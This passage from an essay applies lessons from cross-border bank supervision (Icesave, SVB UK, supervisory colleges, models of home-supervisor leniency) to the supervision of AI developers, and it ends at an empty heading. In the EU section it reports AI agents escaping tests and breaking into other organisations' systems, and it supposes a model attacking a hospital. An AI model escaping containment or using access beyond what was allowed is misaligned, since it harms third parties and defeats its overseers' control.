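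Iceland's government moved domestic deposits into a new bank, where savers could still use them, and left the foreign ones in the old bank. The British government repaid its roughly 300,000 retail savers in full, at a cost of about £4.5 billion. The Dutch government paid its savers up to €100,000 each. Both governments then asked Iceland to refund the minimum that its scheme had promised, about €20,887 per saver. The claim came to roughly €4 billion plus interest, according to Brussels Report, an online publication. That was about €12,500 for each of Iceland's roughly 320,000 people.

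Iceland's parliament passed three laws on repayment. President Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson signed the first in September 2009, but the British and Dutch governments did not accept its conditions. He refused to sign the next two, so each went to a referendum. About 93% of voters rejected the second law in March 2010, and about 60% rejected the third, which set a lower interest rate, in April 2011.

The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces EEA law in Iceland, then took the country to the EFTA Court. It argued that the directive required Iceland to ensure that each saver received at least €20,000 on time. Iceland replied that it only had to set up and supervise a scheme, which the banks were supposed to fund. The court dismissed the case in January 2013. The EFTA Court's *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the case of Icesave dismissed* (2013) explains that the directive did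 not oblige a state to ensure payment in a crisis of this size. The directive largely left open what should happen when a scheme ran out of money, and provided only that depositors could sue the scheme.

The court also rejected two claims of discrimination. Iceland had moved the domestic deposits before the FME made the declaration that activated the guarantee, so it never applied to them. The Surveillance Authority had asked only for the minimum payment, which would not have made foreign savers equal to Icelandic ones. The court did not decide whether Iceland had treated the two groups unequally more broadly.

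A legal commentary, *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do*, calls the ruling worrying because it makes deposit-guarantee schemes much less effective. Brussels Report welcomes it for protecting Icelandic taxpayers. Both are reasonable reactions to a directive that made a country responsible for insuring savers without settling who would pay if the insurance failed. The British and Dutch governments eventually recovered most of their money because Iceland had given depositors priority over Landsbanki's other creditors. The bank's administrators finished paying those priority claims in January 2016.

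### When the foreign office was a subsidiary

Kaupthing, another of the three Icelandic banks, briefly offered its own internet accounts, Kaupthing Edge, through a branch in Britain. It moved them to a British subsidiary, Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander, because the British press was asking whether Iceland's guarantee fund could pay. At the end of September 2008, subsidiaries held 78% of Kaupthing Edge's €5.4 billion of deposits.

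The subsidiaries failed as well, but the British Treasury did not need Iceland's agreement to transfer their retail accounts. On 7 and 8 October it moved the accounts of Heritable and Kaupthing Edge, which held £3 billion for about 180,000 savers, to ING Direct, the British arm of a Dutch bank. British administrators then sold the two subsidiaries' remaining assets to repay the cost of the transfer.

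A subsidiary gives little protection if it has lent its money to the rest of the group. Kaupthing's subsidiary on the Isle of Man had placed several hundred million pounds with the group's London subsidiary, and its savers lost access to their accounts when the London subsidiary failed.

British supervisors had the California lender Silicon Valley Bank turn its London branch into a subsidiary, SVB UK, in August 2022 because the branch had taken so many deposits from British companies. American regulators closed the parent on Friday 10 March 2023. By Monday morning the Bank of England had sold SVB UK, which held about £6.7 billion of deposits, to HSBC for £1, and customers could use their accounts as usual. The American authorities guaranteed every deposit at home but treated depositors at the parent's Cayman Islands branch as ordinary creditors of the failed bank.

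The Bank of England could find a buyer for SVB UK over a weekend because it had legal power over a company with its own balance sheet. The sale also depended on SVB UK being solvent and a large bank wanting it. A subsidiary full of bad loans would have been much harder to sell.

Professional Adviser's *Iceland 'missed chance' to protect UK Icesave depositors* notes that if Icesave had been a subsidiary, British insurance would have covered the first £50,000 of each saver's money. Britain paid everyone in full anyway. The larger benefit of a subsidiary would probably have come much sooner. If the FSA had been able to insist on one in 2006, Landsbanki would have had to match each new deposit with good assets, and it would have grown more slowly or shown its weakness before hundreds of thousands of people had opened accounts.

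Icesave failed chiefly because the rules gave a duty to a country that could not perform it, and no one moved the duty while there was time. The Special Investigation Commission found no discussion of a transfer before 2008, although Icesave had grown fastest in 2007. The EU has since changed only part of the arrangement. A 2014 directive raised the amount that schemes must hold in advance. It also required the host's scheme to pay branch depositors on the home scheme's behalf, but with the home scheme's money, so the home country still bears the cost.

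### How a model reaches a country

An AI developer has no deposits, so its home and host authorities would divide other duties. They would still need to know what each host has power over. Company A could supply its model to a country in four ways, and only one is much like a bank's foreign office.

Company A has no office in India, but people there use its model over the internet. The Indian authorities can test the public version of the model and prosecute people who misuse it. They can also block the service, as India did with TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, though some users would get around the block. India's main leverage is its many users, whom the company would not want to lose.

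Company A's subsidiary in Dublin gives the Irish authorities staff to interview and a company to fine. A bank's subsidiary also protects local savers because it holds its own assets, whereas an AI subsidiary may hold only office leases and customer contracts while the parent controls the model. A host could make the AI subsidiary useful in an emergency by requiring it to keep records of local use, employ people who can investigate misuse, and have the technical power to switch off the service in that country. Requiring it to hold a copy of the model's weights would be a poor equivalent of requiring a bank's subsidiary to hold capital, because each copy gives thieves another target.

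A cloud company may instead resell the model from its own data centres. If the data centres are in the host country, the host authority can order the reseller to identify its customers, keep records and cut off a dangerous account. Such an order may achieve more than one to Company A, which may know little about the reseller's customers. The contract between the two companies determines who watches for misuse and who can install an urgent correction.

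The host has the least control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It can regulate the businesses that run the model and punish people who commit crimes with it. But neither the host nor the developer can recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Almost all the useful supervision has to happen before release, so a country that allows publication is in practice deciding for every country.

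### A division of duties for Company A

No treaty divides the supervision of AI developers between home and host authorities. The table applies the experience of bank supervision to Company A. This assumes that the company's home authority is American and has the legal powers it now lacks.

| Stage | Authority responsible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Home | The staff and data centres are in the US, and a model can become dangerous before anyone abroad can use it |
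| Security of weights | Home, plus any host with copies on its territory | One theft harms every country, but only local officials can inspect the servers in Ireland |
| Internal deployment | Home, plus the UK for work in the London office | The company's own records and staff are the main evidence, and there may be no product for a host to test |
| Release | Both: home examines the model in depth, and each host decides on its own market | Repeating every test would waste effort, but hosts know their own languages, laws and infrastructure |
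| Local misuse | Host, with a duty on home to make the parent company help | Victims, police and witnesses are local, while account records may be in the US |
| Incident reporting | Both: the company reports to home and to every affected host at the same time | A host that waits for the home authority to pass on a warning may lose the hours it needs |

The table makes the home authority responsible for the three stages before release, when most of the important decisions happen. This follows the approach used for bank branches and carries the same danger, that the home authority may be unable to do its job. The American testing unit is small and depends on companies' consent, so a treaty that made it responsible for training today would give it a duty it could not perform. The comparison with Iceland is imperfect because the United States can afford a capable authority and has not created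 one, but the effect on a user in Mumbai would be much the same.

Two safeguards follow from Icesave. First, the agreement should specify the results that the home authority must deliver. The EFTA Court found that Iceland had kept the kind of promise that says only that the home authority "will maintain a testing programme". Anyone could see a breach if the home authority instead promised to examine each new frontier model before the company uses it internally, and to tell the hosts what it found. Second, the agreement should state what happens if the home authority cannot do the work. A host might then gain the right to question the parent company directly, or to keep the next model off its market until someone has examined it. The authorities should settle this while they are on good terms, not in the last weeks before a collapse, as the FSA and the FME tried to do.

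Open-weight models need a stricter release rule because no host can reverse publication. The home authority should consult the main hosts before Company A publishes the weights of a frontier model. This would slow publication and might give foreign governments a way to obstruct a competitor. Setting them a short deadline and requiring them to give technical reasons would limit the risk of obstruction but not remove it.

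### The EU as a host

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so Ireland could not become the lead authority for them as it did for data protection. The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and they apply wherever a developer has its headquarters. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can also be fined just for refusing to provide information. The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

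The AI Office's capacity is much smaller than its powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, has called for the office to get more money and technical expertise. A group of civil society organisations has done the same in an open letter (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They point out that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, which the EU has little means of checking.

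A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and provides them when the AI Office asks. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the office why. Developers of open-weight models are exempt unless their models pose what the act calls systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Company A's Dublin subsidiary could serve as its representative. The office would then have a contact in the EU and access to the documents, but the people who decided how to train the model would still be in San Francisco.

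South Korea has a similar rule. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies with no Korean office to appoint a local representative. The duty applies to companies with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), Korean AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the company's safety reports to the government, and the law treats any breach of the representative's duties as the company's own. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For Company A, the rule would solve the problem of whom to write to. India could copy the rule quickly, but a representative with no power over the model could not make it safer.

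The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, to more than 30 developers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office asked about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the office's earlier approach very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to be ready. Mätzler's view is informed, but Mätzler has a commercial interest in the rule, having founded a firm that acts as a representative for such developers.

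The office soon had a harder case, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. An authority that relies on consent could not have sent such requests. In November the Commission asked for more detail, including how many incidents there were and where they had affected the EU. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Publicly, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

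Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the act "product legislation" because its duties depend on someone placing a model on the market or putting it into service. The act also exempts research, testing and development before that point. Lawyers who take this view say that the act does not cover an accident during a developer's own tests, even if it damages a real company's systems.

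The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this seems to give the Commission little help, because the act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory and no one planned for these agents to leave the laboratory. The Commission has a better argument if the developer already sells the model or later releases it, because it can then ask whether the company properly assessed the model's risks from the start. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to do so. The argument is much weaker for a model that the developer never releases. The act's preamble suggests that purely internal use does not count as placing a model on the market if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

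Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a developer can answer an order to withdraw a model by saying that it has already shut the model down and is using another. He would rather have regulators state which precautions they can demand in advance, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed a safety problem.

If the narrower reading prevails, the EU could do little about a model that Company A used only for its own research in San Francisco, even if the model attacked a hospital in Lyon. French prosecutors could investigate the attack as a crime. Only an American authority would be in a position to examine the model before the attack, and none has the legal right to do so.

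## Checking whether the home authority will protect people abroad

Suppose Congress gave an American authority the right to examine Company A's models before anyone uses them, and enough staff to do it well. The authority would still answer to Americans, who would bear most of the losses whenever it delayed a release, while most of the people it protected would live abroad. A host authority therefore needs to know both whether the home authority is competent and how much danger to people abroad it would accept.

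The law likewise tells bank supervisors to put their own country's financial stability first, as Beck notes in *Regulatory Cooperation on Cross-Border Banking* (2016), a survey of the research. They may therefore give little weight to losses in other countries. Even an honest and able official who follows this mandate exactly can act too late to protect foreign depositors.

### When a national supervisor steps in

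Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2013), in *Supervising cross-border banks*, worked out when such an official would act. In their example, scaled up to a bank with $100 of assets, the bank has $90 of deposits and $10 of shareholders' money. Its supervisor learns how likely the bank's investments are to succeed. Closing the bank now recovers the full $100. If the supervisor lets the bank continue and the investments succeed, they pay $108.50. If they fail, they pay nothing, and the failure costs the wider economy another $50.

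If the bank's chance of success is *q*, letting it continue is worth 108.5*q* − 50(1 − *q*) on average. That is more than $100 only if *q* is above 94.6%, so a supervisor who counted everyone's gains and losses would close the bank once its chance of failure passed 5.4%.

Now suppose that half the depositors live abroad and the supervisor ignores them. Closing the bank returns $55 to people at home, $45 to depositors and $10 to shareholders. If the bank stays open and its gamble succeeds, they receive $63.50. The supervisor now waits to close the bank until the chance of failure passes 7.5%, because domestic shareholders keep all the profit from a successful gamble while foreigners bear half the depositors' losses from a failed one. The table shows this limit for four banks.

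| Bank | Highest chance of failure the supervisor accepts |
|---|---|
| Entirely domestic | 5.4% |
| Half its deposits are foreign | 7.5% |
| Half its assets are foreign | 6.4% |
| Half its shares are foreign | 2.8% |

Foreign assets make the supervisor more lenient because part of the $50 of wider damage then falls on other countries. The supervisor is stricter when the bank has foreign shareholders, because it ignores their share of the profit from letting the bank continue.

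These effects can cancel out. If foreigners hold 40% of the deposits, 40% of the assets and 40% of the shares, the supervisor counts 60% of every gain and every loss, and so acts at the right moment. However international a bank is, it causes no bias if each country's share of the profits matches its share of the losses.

A home supervisor tends to be too lenient with a bank that has large foreign branches, because the deposits and loans are abroad and the shareholders are at home. The host supervisor of a subsidiary tends to be too strict, because the depositors and borrowers are local and the profits go to a foreign parent.

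To test the model, Beck and colleagues collected data on 55 banks in 15 countries that governments rescued, took over or closed between 2007 and 2009. They measured each bank's condition three days before the government stepped in, using the price of a credit default swap, a contract that insures a lender against the bank's default. A high price suggests that the authorities waited until the bank was very weak.

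The average price was about 4.2% of the insured debt per year. Washington Mutual, an American lender, and the three big Icelandic banks had the highest prices. The Icelandic banks had many foreign depositors and borrowers and almost no foreign shareholders, the mix that should produce the longest delay.

Across the sample, each extra percentage point of foreign deposits or assets was associated with a price 0.8% to 1.3% higher at the time of intervention, and each extra point of foreign ownership with a price 0.8% to 1% lower. The researchers checked that their choice of banks had not produced this pattern by adding 40 banks that had needed no intervention, and the pattern held.

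This supports the model, but not very strongly. The simple correlations between foreign shares and prices are not statistically significant, and the pattern appears only after adjusting for other factors, such as the bank's size, state ownership and whether Lehman Brothers had already failed. The result for foreign assets alone is borderline. The sample also includes JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, which took government capital in October 2008 under a general programme for American banks, so the date of that payment is a poor guide to when a supervisor decided to intervene in either bank.

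### The calculation for Company A

Company A's home authority would face a similar choice. Suppose it can delay a new model by a few months for more safety work. The delay costs the world *B* = 1 in lost economic gain (in billions of dollars, say), but removes a flaw that would otherwise cause harm of *H* = 50 with probability *p*. The expected harm is 50*p*, so the world gains from the delay if *p* is above 1/50, or 2%.

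A country that receives a share *b* of the gain and would suffer a share *h* of the harm loses *bB* from the delay and avoids expected harm of *hpH*. It prefers the delay if

*p* > (*B*/*H*) × (*b*/*h*)

If the harm falls in proportion to Company A's users, the results are as follows.

| | Share of gain (*b*) | Share of harm (*h*) | Prefers delay if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 100% | 100% | 2% |
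| United States | 80% | 25% | 6.4% |
| European Union | 10% | 25% | 0.8% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 50% | 0.4% |

Suppose *p* is 4%. The delay would prevent an expected harm of 2 at a cost of 1, so it would be worthwhile for the world as a whole. But the US would lose 0.8 and avoid an expected harm of only 0.5, so an authority that counted only the effects on Americans would allow the release. This is home leniency, and it occurs whenever *p* is between 2% and 6.4%.

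If *p* is 1%, the world would avoid an expected harm of only 0.5 by delaying the release and would lose 1, so it is better off without the delay. The EU, however, would avoid 0.125 and lose 0.1, so it would still want the delay, which is host over-caution. If any host could block a release for the whole world, the most cautious government would decide every case.

Home leniency is the more harmful error in this example. At worst, when *p* is just under 6.4%, it leaves the world worse off by 2.2. A needless delay leaves it worse off by at most 1, the harm from the delay itself. Over-caution could still do more total harm if most new models are fairly safe, because hosts would then delay many harmless releases for each dangerous one they stopped.

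### Changing the shares

The shares and the values of *B* and *H* are invented, and the thresholds depend heavily on them. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | World | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Half the gain goes to users, wherever they live | 2% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| The US would suffer 80% of the harm and the EU 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
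| Delay costs the US another 0.5, which a rival country gains | 2% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| A rival releases a similar model anyway, so delay prevents only half the harm | 4% | 12.8% | 1.6% |

The original example probably understates what people abroad gain. A student in Mumbai may learn a great deal from the model while paying little or nothing for it, and Company A's profits don't include that benefit. Counting such benefits brings the American and European thresholds closer together. It also gives host authorities a reason to question their own caution, since few people complain about being denied a product they have never used.

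Home and host authorities have no such disagreement about accidents that would do most of their damage in the US. For example, a model that its developer uses only internally might damage American power companies' networks before anyone abroad has used it. The home authority would have good reason to prevent this. Hosts can therefore probably trust it more on the security of American data centres than on whether criminals can use the model for fraud in Hindi.

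A global catastrophe also reduces the disagreement, for a different reason. If *H* were 5,000 instead of 50, the world would want a delay once the probability of catastrophe reached 0.02%, and the US would want one at 0.064%. A government that put the probability at 1% would want to wait unless its share of the gain was more than 50 times its share of the harm. Governments would then argue about the probability, and they would find it very hard to tell 0.02% from 0.064%.

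A strategic race, by contrast, gives the home authority reasons not to delay a release. If American officials believe that a delay would hand a lead to China, they will count that loss against delaying, although for the world as a whole China's gain may offset it. They may also argue that delay is pointless if a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model. This argument is sounder because it raises the level of risk needed to justify a delay from every country's point of view, but it depends on a forecast that officials who already want the release will find easy to believe.

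### Why a host may not believe the home authority

The home authority could at least tell the hosts what it knows. But a host that learned that *p* was 4% would want to keep the model out of its market, so the home authority has a reason to understate the danger.

Holthausen and Rønde (2004), in *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, modelled this problem by treating what the host supervisor tells the home supervisor as "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. According to Beck's summary of an earlier version, the host supervisor reports on the local branch and reveals only as much as suits its own country. Holthausen and Rønde found that supervisors cannot reach the best decision about closing a bank unless their countries' interests match perfectly, and that they do better the closer the match. In a later version, *Cooperation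 in International Banking Supervision*, Rønde and Holthausen (2005) found that supervisors close some banks they should keep open and keep open some they should close.

For an AI developer, the information would flow mainly from home to host, because the home authority sees the model first. Suppose the American authority tells the EU that it sees no need for a delay. The EU knows that the American threshold is 6.4%, so it learns only that *p* is below that. If it considers every value from zero to 6.4% equally likely, its average estimate is 3.2%, four times its own threshold. It will then want to hold the model back, even if the true figure is 0.5% and both authorities would have approved the release. The Americans could insist that the figure is 0.5%, but they would have the same reason to say so if it were 5%.

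A lenient home authority therefore makes host authorities too cautious, even about safe models. The home authority can avoid this only by giving hosts something they can check, such as full test results or a place for their own staff at the tests. Another option is to use an assessor with no national stake. Feltenstein and Lagunoff argue that an international auditor of banks would be more credible than national central banks for this reason, even if it were no better informed or more honest.

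### How companies respond

The company can also adapt to its supervisors. In Holthausen and Rønde's model, a bank avoids closure by choosing which countries to invest in. In *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*, Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth (2019) studied what happens when a joint supervisor replaces the national ones and the bank can change its legal structure in response.

In the model, supervisors pay to check a bank's assets. If they find bad ones, they make the bank switch to safer ones, which lowers its profit. A host supervisor will not check a subsidiary if checking would cost more than it expects to save its own deposit insurance fund. A joint supervisor may check it anyway, because the results help it decide whether to check the parent bank too. The bank can then turn the subsidiary into a branch, which supervisors check less because the parent and the branch are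 liable for each other's debts.

The opposite can happen where checking is cheap. The joint supervisor may check a subsidiary less than the host did, since the subsidiary's risky profits can help cover the parent's losses. Some banks will turn branches into subsidiaries to benefit from this. In both cases, the bank ends up with no more checking than before, and often less.

Less checking is not always worse. In the model, changing a subsidiary into a branch reduces the total cost to the public because the two offices support each other, and the opposite change increases it.

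Calzolari and colleagues give the example of Nordea, a Swedish bank, which turned its subsidiaries in Denmark, Finland and Norway into branches in January 2017. Later that year it announced plans to move its head office to Finland, which would put it under the euro area's joint supervisor. Nordea adapted its structure, but it is not a clear case of a bank escaping supervision, because it chose to move under the joint supervisor.

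There is more direct evidence that banks exploit gaps between supervisors. A VoxEU column on research by Beck and others reports that banking groups shift risk when supervisors begin to cooperate, because most agreements leave out some of the countries where a group operates. The column adds that some regulatory policies can limit this shifting.

Company A could respond in similar ways. If the American and European authorities jointly examined every model that its Dublin subsidiary offered, Company A could close the subsidiary and sell through a reseller. If they examined only released models, it could keep its most capable model for internal use. The authorities would do better to choose models for joint examination by their capabilities, regardless of who sells them or whether they are released.

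### Whether reputation restrains the home authority

The analysis so far assumes that the home authority counts only gains and losses to its own people. Officials may also care somewhat about foreigners, and even a little concern would lower their threshold considerably. If American officials gave gains and losses abroad a fifth of the weight of those at home, their threshold would fall from 6.4% to 4.2%.

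Authorities may also have narrower aims than national welfare. A safety agency that fears blame will be stricter than the formula suggests, and one that has grown close to the industry will be more lenient. Beck and colleagues show that in either case foreign shares push a bank supervisor in the same directions, as long as it gives some weight to each of the three groups: depositors, shareholders and borrowers.

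The assumption that both authorities know *p* is much less plausible. Two competent teams could test the same model, and one could put the danger at 1% and the other at 10%. That gap is wider than the one between the American and European thresholds. Some disagreements that look like national bias will be honest disagreements about evidence, and authorities will sometimes use a convenient estimate to justify a biased decision.

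The strongest objection to this argument is that the authorities will deal with each other repeatedly. Three-quarters of Company A's users live abroad. If the American authority misled their governments once, those governments would be suspicious of every later model, which would hurt Company A and, in turn, the US.

This reply works only if the hosts find out about the deception. In the earlier example, the model has a 4% chance of causing harm and the US gains 0.3 by allowing its release. If hosts who discovered the deception would delay later releases, and the US would lose 1 in total as a result, the threat deters the authority only when the chance of discovery is above 30%. If hosts discover the truth only when the harm occurs, that chance is 4%. Reputation should therefore restrain an authority fairly well on frequent, visible problems such as fraud, but poorly on rare disasters. Hosts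 can raise the chance of discovery by testing models themselves.

Repeated dealing also matters less when the stakes are highest. Beck remarks that an agreement between supervisors loses value as the bank's share price falls, because the countries' interests diverge as failure approaches. When Fortis, a bank with large operations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, ran into trouble in 2008, the three governments began a joint rescue, but then each dealt with its own part of the bank.

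Cooperation between supervisors does seem to help in ordinary times. *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* studies its effects using hand-collected information on agreements among 4,278 pairs of countries. According to a summary by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner found that banks tend to be more stable where supervisors cooperate more, but only among relatively small cross-border banks. The benefit comes mainly from banks holding less risky assets, and supervisors find asset risk hard to judge from a distance. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where outsiders also see little. But a frontier developer probably has more in common with the large, complex banks, for which the research found no such benefit.

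The American record on AI is too short to show whether the government will protect people abroad. It used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, which shows it is willing to restrict an American developer. But export controls exist to protect American security, so their use is poor evidence that the government is concerned about people in India.

### How to tell which error is larger

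Bank researchers could use the price of insuring a bank's debt as an outside measure of its health when the authorities acted. AI models have no equivalent price, but the authorities could create a rough substitute by agreeing on a set of tests and recording the results whenever an authority allows, delays or restricts a model. If the American authority regularly allowed models with worse results than other authorities would accept, that would suggest it was too lenient as the home authority. Hosts may have been too cautious if the models they held back caused no harm in the countries that allowed them, though a few years without harm would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

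Such a record could not show whether an authority was acting in its national interest or was just cautious in general. A better test would compare how the same authority treats different developers. If the EU is cautious about Company A because it receives only 10% of the gain, it should be noticeably less cautious about a French developer whose profits stay in Europe. If it is equally strict with both, its caution has some other cause. Researchers could also compare how quickly the American authority makes Company A fix flaws that mainly hurt Americans and those that mainly hurt people elsewhere.

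These comparisons would take years to yield enough cases, since Beck and colleagues found only a modest pattern even with 55 banks. A blind trial would be faster. Officials in Washington and Brussels would receive the same test results for a dozen models, without the developers' names or countries, and write down which models they would delay. They would then judge a second, similar set with the names included. If the Americans became more lenient towards American models once they saw the names, or the Europeans became stricter towards them, the hosts would have direct evidence of bias.

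## Setting up a college and judging whether it works

A host authority that suspects the home authority of bias can check the home authority's judgement only by seeing the evidence behind it. Bank supervisors share much of their evidence with one another in supervisory colleges. The Basel Committee first published principles for colleges in 2010, revised them in 2014 and issued them in their present form in January 2026.

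### The seven principles

The Basel Committee would expect the college for the Toronto bank with a branch in Singapore and a subsidiary in Chile to work as follows.

1. **Objectives.** The Canadian, Singaporean and Chilean supervisors help one another understand the bank's risks, and build up trust. They do this all year, by phone and email as well as in meetings.
2. **Structure.** Canada, as home supervisor, designs the college to fit the bank. If it leaves a host out, it should explain why when asked.
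3. **Information.** Members promptly share what they know about the bank's main risks, within the limits of confidentiality agreements. They might exchange risk assessments, stress test results and plans for inspections.
4. **Channels.** Canada provides secure ways to communicate, often a website. For the largest banks, the main supervisors should meet at least once a year.
5. **Joint work.** Members can inspect the bank together or divide up a review, if they agree to and their laws allow it.
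6. **Dealings with the bank.** Canada talks to the parent and each host talks to its local office, and they try to give consistent messages. The bank's managers may attend part of a meeting.
7. **Crisis preparedness.** The college keeps emergency contacts and a chart of the group's companies up to date. For the most important banks, a separate crisis management group does the detailed planning.

A college generally does not make decisions. If the Chilean supervisor thinks the subsidiary needs more capital and the Canadian supervisor disagrees, Chile can raise the subsidiary's requirement under Chilean law, and Canada can leave the group's requirement where it is. Singapore has less leverage because it hosts a branch, whose capital is the parent's capital. If Singapore cannot persuade Canada that the bank is too weak, it can only restrict what the branch does locally.

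Supervisors who share work remain responsible for their own decisions. Large banks use their own statistical models to work out how much capital they need, and a Canadian team might check one of these models for both Canada and Chile. The Chilean supervisor can use the team's results, but it is still responsible for letting the Chilean subsidiary use the model. A college therefore cannot replace a missing home supervisor, as the members of BCCI's college found.

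The seven principles are only guidelines, and the International Monetary Fund does not assess countries against them as it does with the Core Principles.

### Who gets a seat

The home supervisor chooses the members and has to balance including more supervisors against keeping discussion candid. The Basel Committee warns that the larger a college is, the less its members may effectively share. It describes three ways to deal with this. A bank with only a few important supervisors can have a single college. A bank with many can have a core college and a universal college. The core college, sometimes just two supervisors, sees detailed material such as capital plans, while the universal college receives a broader picture. The home supervisor can also add variable groups for one region, business line or type of risk.

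The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015) shows how much practice varies. One bank had a general college of 38 supervisors and no core college. Another had only a core college, with four host countries. A third had five hosts in its core college and ten more in an extended one. Members of the wider groups often felt they were missing the important discussions. One home supervisor responded by holding breakfast briefings to tell them what the core college had said.

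Home and host supervisors have had some of their most serious disagreements over who should be a member of the college, partly because a country can rely heavily on a bank that does little of its business there. In 2017 UniCredit, an Italian bank, had 24% of the banking market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its subsidiary there made up only 0.4% of the group's balance sheet, according to the Systemic Risk Centre. A home supervisor that looked only at the group's assets would leave Bosnia out. The Basel Committee now tells home supervisors to consider the bank's importance to the country as well as the country's importance to the bank. In 2015, however, few home supervisors told hosts which criteria they had used to choose members. Some hosts turned down invitations because attending took too much time and money.

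### The European Union's stronger version

The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) name the EU as an exception to the rule that colleges do not make decisions. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive obliges the home supervisor of a cross-border bank to set up a college. The supervisors of the parent and the subsidiaries must try to agree on how much capital the group and each subsidiary should hold above the general minimum. They have four months to reach a joint decision after the home supervisor circulates its report on the group's risks. The decision binds them all, and they normally update it every year. They also make joint decisions on liquidity.

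Suppose the home supervisor wants a subsidiary to hold an extra 2% of capital and the host wants 4%. Either can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates bank supervisors, before the four months are over. The EBA then has a month to settle it, and both supervisors must follow its decision. If neither refers the dispute, the host sets the figure for the subsidiary and the home supervisor sets the figure for the group, each after considering the other's view.

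This fallback is much like what happens in an ordinary college. The deadline still helps because it forces the supervisors to quantify their disagreement. The possibility of mediation also discourages each supervisor from insisting on a figure it could not defend to a third party.

The arrangement depends on the members applying the same law and answering to the same courts. Some supervisors from outside the EU have contributed to the joint risk assessments, but many have not, including some important ones. The Basel Committee concluded in 2015 that joint decisions on capital were probably unrealistic for countries without a common legal framework. The United States, the EU and India share no such framework for AI and have no common equivalent of the EBA.

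### What supervisors say about their colleges

Most of the evidence on colleges comes from the supervisors who take part in them. For its 2015 report, the Basel Committee heard 13 case studies, mostly from home supervisors describing colleges they ran. It concluded that colleges had continued to improve, but it did not try to judge whether any particular college was effective.

In one case, a home supervisor shared mostly public information with its extended college, despite having confidentiality agreements, until several hosts said they were learning very little. It then began to share its own findings. Bank managers sometimes gave presentations written for investors. Another home supervisor made its meetings useful by passing the hosts' concerns to the bank, which had to correct the problems and report how it had done so.

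Two years later, the Basel Committee surveyed its members for its *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017). Supervisors again reported progress, but home supervisors were more positive than hosts. Hosts were less sure how much their contributions influenced the overall assessment of a bank. Most hosts believed they had useful information for crisis planning, but most also described their contribution to that planning as limited or non-existent.

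The EBA's assessment is somewhat more independent, because its staff attend college meetings but do not run the colleges. In 2025 they followed six colleges closely and attended nine meetings. The EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) rates cooperation as good overall and the main documents as clear and well reasoned. It also found that hosts could be more active and that in some colleges the home supervisor asked most of the difficult questions. Members still discussed the bank mainly one company at a time, although the point of a college is to see the whole group. Some colleges agreed parts of their joint decisions mostly in writing, with little discussion of the proposed figures.

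Six colleges are a small sample, and the EBA picked some of them because it expected room for improvement. It also has a legal duty to promote colleges, which may make it kinder to them. But it has made some of the same criticisms for years. In 2017 it found that some colleges were late in sending out required documents on capital and liquidity, and in its report for 2018 it again asked for papers to arrive on time. In 2025, members still sometimes received papers only shortly before a meeting.

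Frequent meetings do not guarantee joint action. In 2015, 74% of the colleges that the EBA followed closely exceeded the minimum contact its staff expected, up from 50% a year earlier, but the EBA remained concerned that their work programmes contained few or no joint activities. A&O Shearman's *EBA fifth and final report on the functioning of AML/CFT colleges*, a law firm's summary, describes a similar pattern in the separate colleges that deal with money laundering, which exchanged information effectively but made limited progress in discussing a coordinated response to shared risks. BCCI's college also struggled to turn meetings into joint action.

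### What researchers have measured

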